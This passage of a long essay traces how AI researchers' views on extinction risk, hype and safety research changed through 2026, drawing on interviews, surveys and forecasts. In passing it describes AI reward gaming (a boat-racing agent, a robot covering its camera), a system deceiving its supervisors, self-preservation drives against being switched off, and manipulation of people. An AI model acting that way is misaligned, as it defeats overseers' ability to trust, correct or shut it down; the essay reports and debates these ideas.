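Some groups have tried to bring the sides together. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address current and future harms. In March 2026 the institute published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" from a broad coalition, which warned about AI replacing people at work and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" had complained about concentrated power three years earlier.

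Roytburg and Miller propose that researchers share their methods as well. Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' methods for examining what happens inside a model to audit a hiring program for bias. Safety researchers could learn from ethics researchers how to involve the people a system affects, which could help them decide whose values the system should follow. Roytburg and Miller also want joint tests of whether a model can resist attempts to misuse it while treating different groups fairly. They presented the work to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

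## What the association with hype cost safety researchers, and what it brought them

Some AI researchers see colleagues who warn about extinction as cranks, and others see them as salesmen. Either reputation could hurt a researcher's career, because publications, grants and jobs in academia depend on the opinions of other academics. But the expectation of very powerful AI also attracted donors, companies and governments, some of which wanted to hear from the people giving the warnings or hire them.

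### Insults and the case for keeping quiet

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects phrases critics have used to dismiss worries about AI, including "pseudoscientific", "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "hype". Nine of the phrases, including "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse", come from one 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski. Others come from blog posts and from a think tank that gave AI "alarmists" its annual Luddite Award. The list shows that people mocked the subject in public, but not that hiring committees or grant panels thought the same way.

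Yampolskiy also sorts the objections to AI risk into six groups. Most are about technology or priorities, such as the claims that superintelligence is impossible or that climate change matters more. He considers some objections biased, including one he calls "Keep it Quiet", the argument that talking about the risk could endanger research funding, invite regulation and bring on another AI winter. He encountered a version of this argument after he co-wrote a 2016 paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Senior researchers contacted him and his co-authors because they worried about the paper's effect on the development and funding of AI.

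Earlier AI winters followed broken promises, but warnings might cause one too. If superintelligence failed to arrive, funders might feel as misled by the people who had feared it as by those who had promised it. Frightened voters might also demand rules that slow research. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same objections, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who feared that regulation would stifle innovation, that AI would become "a dirty phrase" and that another winter would follow. They answer that silence would be worse for the field, because a public that had heard only about the benefits would lose more trust when something went wrong. That is a fair point about accidents, but it doesn't address funders who feel misled because nothing happened. No winter has followed the warnings so far.

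Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also discuss the accusation that the warnings make money. Some critics said Elon Musk raised the alarm to increase sales. The survey's reply is that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first made this charge, so the conspiracy "falls flat". The donation is evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can also profit from a warning. Another critic called MIRI's work "comical pseudo-intellectual nonsense" published for money. The survey's answer is that a non-profit looking for easy money would hardly pick such an obscure subject. That answer was stronger when MIRI started than in 2023, when the subject was no longer obscure.

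Advocates wrote both catalogues, and Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if AI safety flourished. He also uses labels of his own, calling the more extreme sceptics "AI Risk Deniers" and comparing them to people who deny climate change. He passes on a suggestion to "create reputation costs" to prevent misinformation about superintelligence, which an academic who doubted the danger could reasonably find threatening.

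### From ridicule to lost work

Interviews provide the most direct evidence that researchers expect ridicule to influence decisions about their careers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with people at AI companies and universities about AI that could take over AI research. One participant said that anyone who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulated freely in Silicon Valley. Another said company leaders encouraged the discussion, whereas in a university "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". The "or something" suggests that the speaker had no particular grant in mind. The interviews are good evidence of fear and ridicule, but weaker evidence that funders punish anyone.

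Fear alone can keep researchers quiet, and its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers they decided not to write. David Krueger, whose memoir describes the mockery in Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that extinction risk had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He was there, but he is also a campaigner and was making a claim about what other people felt. Yampolskiy likewise lists fear of retaliation by important AI researchers as a reason for scepticism, but doesn't say who had expressed that fear.

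There is even less evidence about peer review. One researcher reported in November 2025 that journals had rejected a paper on transformative AI seven times without sending it to reviewers. *Futures*, a journal about the future, said the topic was outside its scope. But editors turn down many papers unread, and one author's experience can't show whether they treat this subject worse than others.

The main evidence on supervision is Krueger's memoir, which describes a supervisor who argued with him at length but doesn't show that the supervisor held back his career. Nobody seems to have compared how safety researchers and similar colleagues fare when they apply for academic jobs. Krueger became an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, and CIFAR's *David Krueger* records that the Canadian research organisation appointed him to an AI chair in 2025. His success shows that a career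 could survive the association with hype, but not how many other researchers gave up, since people who leave a field rarely write memoirs about it.

### What Gates heard

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 AI researchers who had not chosen to take part in this argument. The interviews, which Gates (2022) described in a talk that June, took place between 2 February and 4 March and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates had emailed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and did not mention risks from advanced AI in the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people who already had strong opinions.

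About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they already saw this happening. In one boat-racing game, for example, designers rewarded an AI for points, and it learned to circle a corner of the course collecting them instead of finishing the race.

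Fewer accepted the argument that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Some said that reward functions don't work that way or that people could physically stop the machines. Others expected human oversight or other AI systems to control them. Someone could raise any of these objections without having an opinion of the people who make the argument.

The researchers Gates interviewed also commonly made the old complaints about how the public saw AI and about comparisons with *The Terminator*, and some worried about another AI winter. But most had never thought about what AI might be like in fifty years, because their work gave them no reason to. The interviews therefore suggest much indifference alongside the hostility that Krueger remembers, though researchers may be more polite to an interviewer than to a labmate.

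When Gates asked researchers what would persuade them to work on alignment, some wanted a specific research problem, and others wanted examples in current systems. One had tried long-term safety work and found it depressing because there was no community to join. Few wanted to change fields, which is a lot of work whatever one thinks of the new one.

### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked more directly what AI experts knew about safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

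Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Gates quoted to the Stanford audience, expresses this idea. About 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

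The table gives some of Field's results. The last three columns show average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
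| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in the column for safety researchers are probably less precise than they look. Each is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. People interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply to the survey.

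77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too distant to worry about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. These views can be consistent, because "catastrophic risks" could mean autonomous weapons or propaganda. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The 77% therefore can't all be counted as worried about extinction. Still, only 17% thought safety work often wastes time, which would be surprising if the profession despised the whole subject.

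But the association with hype persisted. Field asked participants to read a short text and say what they found implausible in it. One complained that it "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used", because it extrapolated from a trend in computing. Researchers had said something similar about the singularity in 2009.

### Whether sceptics just hadn't read the arguments

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction*, says much the same about his colleagues. If they are right, safety researchers mainly need to explain themselves better.

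In Field's data, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only 23% of the sample knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is only three or four people.

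Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Someone who worries about AI will read about it and pick up the vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and worried about the risk because both go with their job, so they alone could produce part of the correlation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an account of how this happens more widely. People who find the introductory arguments weak stop reading, so the deeper arguments reach mostly those who already believed the first ones. Believers then notice that nearly everyone who knows the arguments agrees with them. This undermines the survey's repeated claim that the more people learn about AI risk, the more seriously they take it.

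Field included a small experiment, which is one way to separate these explanations. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect a larger shift. But five minutes of reading does little to remedy ignorance, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text.

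Gates's interviews gave people a longer explanation. When Gates's team contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. But there was no comparison group. Gates had also argued back in the interviews and was openly afraid of dying early because of AGI, so some researchers may have said what they thought a pleasant interviewer hoped to hear.

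The full set of 97 interviews is clearer evidence that ignorance alone doesn't explain the scepticism. Fifty-five researchers accepted the alignment argument at some point in the conversation, and 30 of them had never heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only a bit more likely to accept the argument. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the scepticism, especially among people who knew the idea only from films. But many of the sceptics in Gates's interviews listened to the argument and disagreed with it, and they might have remained sceptical after reading more.

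The safety researchers Field studied, for their part, were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts. This gives a little support to the old complaint that the people giving the warnings didn't know the technology.

### Making it ordinary engineering

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered their colleagues a different way into the subject. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author was Dario Amodei, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its main example is a cleaning robot, and it asks five questions about it:

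1. How can designers stop the robot from doing damage on the way to its goal, such as knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster?
2. How can they stop it from gaming its reward, for instance by switching off its own camera so that it sees no mess?
3. How can it learn what people want when they have time to check only a little of its work?
4. How can it try out new ways of cleaning without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket?
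5. How can it stay safe in a factory if it learned to clean in an office?

Amodei and his co-authors wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their case for safety research therefore didn't depend on claims about how capable AI would become. A student could work on the vase problem without predicting when AGI would arrive, so a colleague who thought AGI was hype had no reason to object. Reviewers could also check whether a proposed solution worked.

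The problems still mattered to people who feared extinction. A robot that covers its camera to earn a reward is a harmless version of a powerful system that deceives its supervisors for the same reason. Field recounts that Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the paper, later described the two ways of thinking. In the engineering approach, researchers start from existing systems and look at problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. In the philosophical approach, they think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible today.

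The engineering version had a drawback, because someone who knows AI safety as research on vases and mops may never hear why its founders were frightened. That may partly explain the polite indifference Krueger met at conferences around 2016.

Researchers also became careful with words. Gates called the Stanford talk "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" and then told the audience that it was really about risks from advanced AI. In the interviews, Gates described AGI by what it could do, such as the job of a chief executive, and tried to steer people away from discussing consciousness. Yampolskiy passes on advice for introducing the subject to general audiences, which includes avoiding science fiction and "overly vivid or grave disaster scenarios", and citing Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, whose warnings had greatly annoyed AI researchers. Careful wording gets people to listen,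 but they may feel tricked if they later discover that a mildly titled talk was about extinction.

### Money, jobs and a hearing

Other people built institutions of their own. Yampolskiy says AI safety "was born outside of academia" because most mainstream researchers were sceptical. In June 2022 Gates listed safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and groups at several universities. Gates also named Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund as funders for students and faculty. Researchers who no longer relied on grant panels now depended on a few rich donors. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX fund collapsed in November 2022, and its founder went to prison for fraud.

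The company jobs paid far better than university jobs and offered, or seemed to offer, access to the strongest models. Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study such models, although some company employees have little more access than academics do.

Safety advocates gained publicity, which they had worked for. When campaigners circulated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, they wrote in an email that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks", according to The Logic's *Doom Inc*. The statement made headlines around the world. Advocates also gained political access. Krueger described the taboo on his subject to a parliament that had invited him to speak.

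Even the publicity could associate safety researchers with hype. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and others about why they were still worried. *MIT Technology Review* published the interviews in a package of stories called "Hype Correction".

Open Philanthropy was paying for safety research years before ChatGPT because its staff took the danger seriously, so hype doesn't explain all the support that safety researchers received. But donors and companies did expect AI to become very powerful soon, the same expectation that made academics suspicious. Talking about AGI could embarrass a doctoral student in her department and help her in an interview at Anthropic. The association with hype probably did more harm to researchers who wanted to stay in universities, and more of the money went to those willing to leave.

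### Whether separation made the suspicion worse

A researcher who thinks academics won't give her a fair hearing has good reason to publish elsewhere, but academics then have less chance to judge her work. Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community by observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with an outsized influence on policy. They saw a risk that everyone in such a community would come to think alike. An outsider who already suspected a cult or a lobbying operation would find plenty of support for either suspicion in these findings.

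Still, separation can't have caused the original suspicion, because the AAAI's panel dismissed the warnings in 2009, when the field had little money and no company jobs to offer. Nobody has measured academic attitudes in a way that would show whether the new institutions made them worse. The institutions could have done so by tying safety researchers to donors and AI companies. They could also have improved attitudes by funding technical papers that sceptics could judge for themselves.

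Some people in the field wanted to return to ordinary academic standards. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues for more peer-reviewed papers because they force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. It adds that the lack of such problems may be keeping away excellent researchers who already believe the subject matters. But peer review is slow, and Transformer describes the time it takes to write papers as a huge turnoff for people who expect human-level AI soon.

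*An alignment journal coming soon* proposes a compromise. The organisers plan to pay and name reviewers, and to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's guide to what it contributes and whom it is for. This should make reviewing faster and let outsiders see why a paper passed. Whether it also impresses sceptical academics will depend largely on who the reviewers are. If they all come from the safety community, a sceptic will see the same people vouching for one another. Sceptical reviewers would give the journal's approval more weight, but the organisers would have to persuade them to read the papers.

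## How AI researchers' opinions changed

Many AI researchers had ignored arguments about extinction because they thought powerful AI was a long way off. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, concluded that progress in language models over those two years had surprised most experts. Some of them began to reconsider the danger.

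### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, at 75, so that he could speak more freely. He told a conference at MIT that he had recently changed his views on how well AI systems could reason, Fortune (2023) reported. He said a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would have learned how to manipulate people, so it could get them to pull levers it couldn't pull itself. In other interviews around that time, he said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He also thought computers had an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it with the others immediately, while people have to teach one another slowly.

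On the day of Hinton's talk, Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with him. Bengio had signed the pause letter in March, pointing out that the latest chatbots could trick people into thinking they were talking to another person. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and Hinton used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. They now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades.

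By 2016 Bengio had called the concern valid but not pressing, so expecting powerful AI sooner was enough to change his conclusion. The two reversals are therefore good evidence that the speed of progress had astonished people who understood the technology. They are weaker evidence that powerful AI would be dangerous, and Bostrom and Russell had set out most of that argument years earlier.

Neither man had an obvious reason to announce that his life's work might be a disaster, and Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes both as "wracked with contrition". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests that Hinton may be even more famous for his campaign than for his research, but he had already won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and hardly needed the publicity.

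Yann LeCun, who shared that award with them, saw the same chatbots but did not change his mind. He argued that systems trained on text don't understand the physical world, have no lasting memory and can't really plan, and in 2024 he said that nobody had even a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat. He also argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers could build very clever machines without it. Recent progress has weakened his first argument much more than his second, which doesn't depend on how capable AI is. The usual answer to the second is Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power, even if the machine didn't evolve.

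### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. Nobody in the leadership of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, signed. The organisers avoided forged signatures like those on the pause letter by confirming each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

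The sentence contains no date, probability or policy. People who see a 1% chance of extinction and people who see a 50% chance could both sign it. This made it easy for people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign, but a signature reveals little about what the signatory expects.

The organisers wrote in a short preamble that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. That was a sensible aim in a field where people feared ridicule, since a doctoral student who worried in private could now point to Hinton. The statement also gave critics a list on which company bosses appeared next to professors. In November, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* conceded that the people giving the warnings might be sincere, but argued that others were exploiting them.

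### What the surveys measured

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Unlike a list of signatures on a statement, these surveys give some indication of how many researchers disagree with it. The largest had 2,778 respondents (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Her team asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science.

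| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Conferences | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2 | 2061 | late 2130s | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 6 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' forecasts hardly moved, or moved in opposite directions depending on the question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059, based on an early analysis, as the year by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It described the wait as eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT, that forecast moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent forecast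 for all occupations becoming fully automatable moved 48 years earlier.

The typical researcher came to expect powerful AI much sooner but gave the same 5% chance, shown in the last column, that its long-run effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The question about long-run effects has no deadline, so a researcher could move their forecast for powerful AI from 2060 to 2047 without thinking it more likely to go wrong.

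The 2024 wave is harder to compare with the earlier ones. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* didn't report the results until September 2026. The rest of the title is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates evidently moved earlier again. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 wave was much larger. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome, the figure Scott Alexander used against the cynics. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Concern may have grown, but the choice of question could also explain a small rise.

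### How wording and silence affect the results

Anyone who expects machines to do every task better than people in 2047 should also expect them to be able to do every job by then, yet the two wordings produced dates 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the gap look more reasonable than it is by describing the earlier date as the one for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from Bostrom's 2013 survey, and Grace's is much more demanding. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself. Perhaps respondents pictured a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation" and something on a screen when they read "task".

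Questions about extinction have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method covers four of them. The median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. The median was probably higher because mentioning loss of control gave respondents a story to imagine.

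The choice of average also matters. When 1,321 researchers answered the general question in 2023, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. A campaigner can therefore accurately quote 16% from the survey, and a sceptic 5%.

These problems make any single figure unreliable, but the trend is more reliable. AI Impacts used mostly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, and both dates moved in the same direction. Respondents may misunderstand "every task", but there is no reason to think they misunderstood it differently in 2023 than in 2022.

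Non-response could distort the trend more. Suppose that 30% of all researchers are worried about extinction and that this never changes. In the first survey, about 15% of both the worried and the unworried reply, so 30% of the replies come from worried researchers. By the second survey, extinction is in the news, and 20% of worried researchers reply but only 13% of the others. The overall response rate is still about 15%, but about 40% of the replies now come from worried researchers. The surveys would show worry rising from 30% to 40% although nobody had changed their mind.

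Grace's team looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but it could only compare groups by what it knew about people who hadn't replied, which didn't include their opinions. The review of forecasting warns that the surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The move from two conferences to six in 2023 could also have shifted the dates, if authors at the other four expected faster progress. These problems are unlikely to explain all of the 13-year and 48-year changes, especially since Hinton and Bengio described the same change in their own thinking.

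The organisers of an event at Harvard University on extinction by AI asked their audience almost the same extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer before anyone had spoken was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean, and that the median was about ten times theirs. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and this one took place more than two years after the survey.

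Survey results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. The survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so these estimates are not directly comparable to a 5% chance of extinction.

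### The disappointment of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after promising a great deal. Sam Altman soon admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch. He also told reporters that smart people get "overexcited about a kernel of truth" during bubbles. An MIT study then reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, mostly in that they brought no measurable return. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented all this as vindication for Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had been calling AI overhyped for years.

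Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* (2025) that the perception of AI as a possible threat to humanity "came to a screeching halt" on the day GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Journalists and investors had treated the warnings about AI and the sales pitch as one story, so a disappointing product seemed to refute both. But it was at most evidence about timing, and we can learn little from it about what a much better model would do.

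In December, MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction* package discussed what it called a resetting of expectations. It included the article with the interviews with Hinton and other worried researchers, which begins, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer" (extracted in Obsolete). Just before Christmas, Fortune (2025) reported that critics and ordinary users still believed that progress had stalled or that AI produced only slop.

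AI was still improving when GPT-5 launched. Less than three weeks earlier, it had achieved its gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with computer-checkable answers, the best score rose from 2% to about 41% over the period covered by forecasts for 2025. People had judged GPT-5 against what OpenAI had led them to expect and against the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 was a smaller step because OpenAI had released a series of stronger models, such as o1 and o3, since GPT-4. The MIT study measured whether companies were making money from AI, not what AI could do.

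Disappointment with GPT-5 brought some readers round to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these readers that they might not have understood it. Their argument was about how slowly people and organisations put new abilities to use, so it didn't require AI to stop improving.

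### How the forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for AI executives' hype. Eighteen months later, Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
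|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
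| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well.

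The experts' forecast looks worst in the last row. The median respondent in the 2024 survey expected AI to take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which an American institute offered $1 million each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years later, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Marcus called such progress "pure fantasy" in July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it.

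Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a comparable later step may be from 10% to 20% rather than 10% to 12%, so a small early gain can start a very steep rise.

He chose which forecasts to discuss, and the result helps him against critics who had called him gullible. Other checks are less one-sided. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 32 predictions from Grace's 2016 survey with events and judged the experts' overall expectations "just right". Epoch AI, a research group, looked at forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the median mostly good. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, though, the median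 forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. So "Almost everyone underestimated it" fairly describes 2026 but not the whole decade.

Not everything sped up. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, so similar progress may not follow in managing a company or running a laboratory.

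Still, the general charge of hype has proved mostly wrong. Someone who ignored AI executives after GPT-5 would have made worse predictions about 2026 than someone who believed them but added a year to their timelines. The executives turned out to have exaggerated rather little, although they had a motive to do so and individual claims could still go beyond the evidence.

### Why being right about progress does not prove the danger

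Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of being built this century and, if built, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is then 5%. If the results of 2026 persuade her that powerful AI is 95% likely, that estimate rises to 9.5%. A colleague who agrees about progress but thinks powerful AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe goes from 0.05% to 0.095%. No matter how many theorems AI proves, his estimate can't rise above 0.1% unless something changes his mind about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

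Daniel Kokotajlo's record is a good test of how far to trust warnings of disaster from people who foresaw AI's progress. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a description of what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He conceded this, which is stronger evidence than their judgment because they are his opponents. His record is a reason to take his views on the speed of AI seriously, but it gives less support to his views on what AI will do to the world, which depend on how people, companies and governments react.

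The progress in AI refutes the argument that the danger can be dismissed because powerful AI is a fantasy or centuries away. Sceptics now have to explain why very capable systems would be safe or why people would be able to control them, as LeCun has tried to do.

### Warnings from inside the field in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and the signatories saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Stephanie Chan, a signatory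 who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress was still a surprise every few months, however often the predictions changed.

By September, some well-known researchers were warning that danger could come soon. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI alignment for many years, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Both men work on safety, so their concern isn't a sign that opinion in the wider field has changed.

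*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Taken at face value, this would have been astonishing in 2015, when hardly anyone in the field wanted to discuss the matter. But a researcher can want a slowdown because of unemployment, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies, without expecting extinction. The survey also can't extend the series in Grace's surveys, because those asked for probabilities.

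### The position of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan

Researchers who expect rapid progress have options besides welcoming superintelligence or trying to stop it. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues described their alternative with a chart of two questions: whether someone takes seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects, such as regulations, habits and the time it takes to reorganise a workplace.

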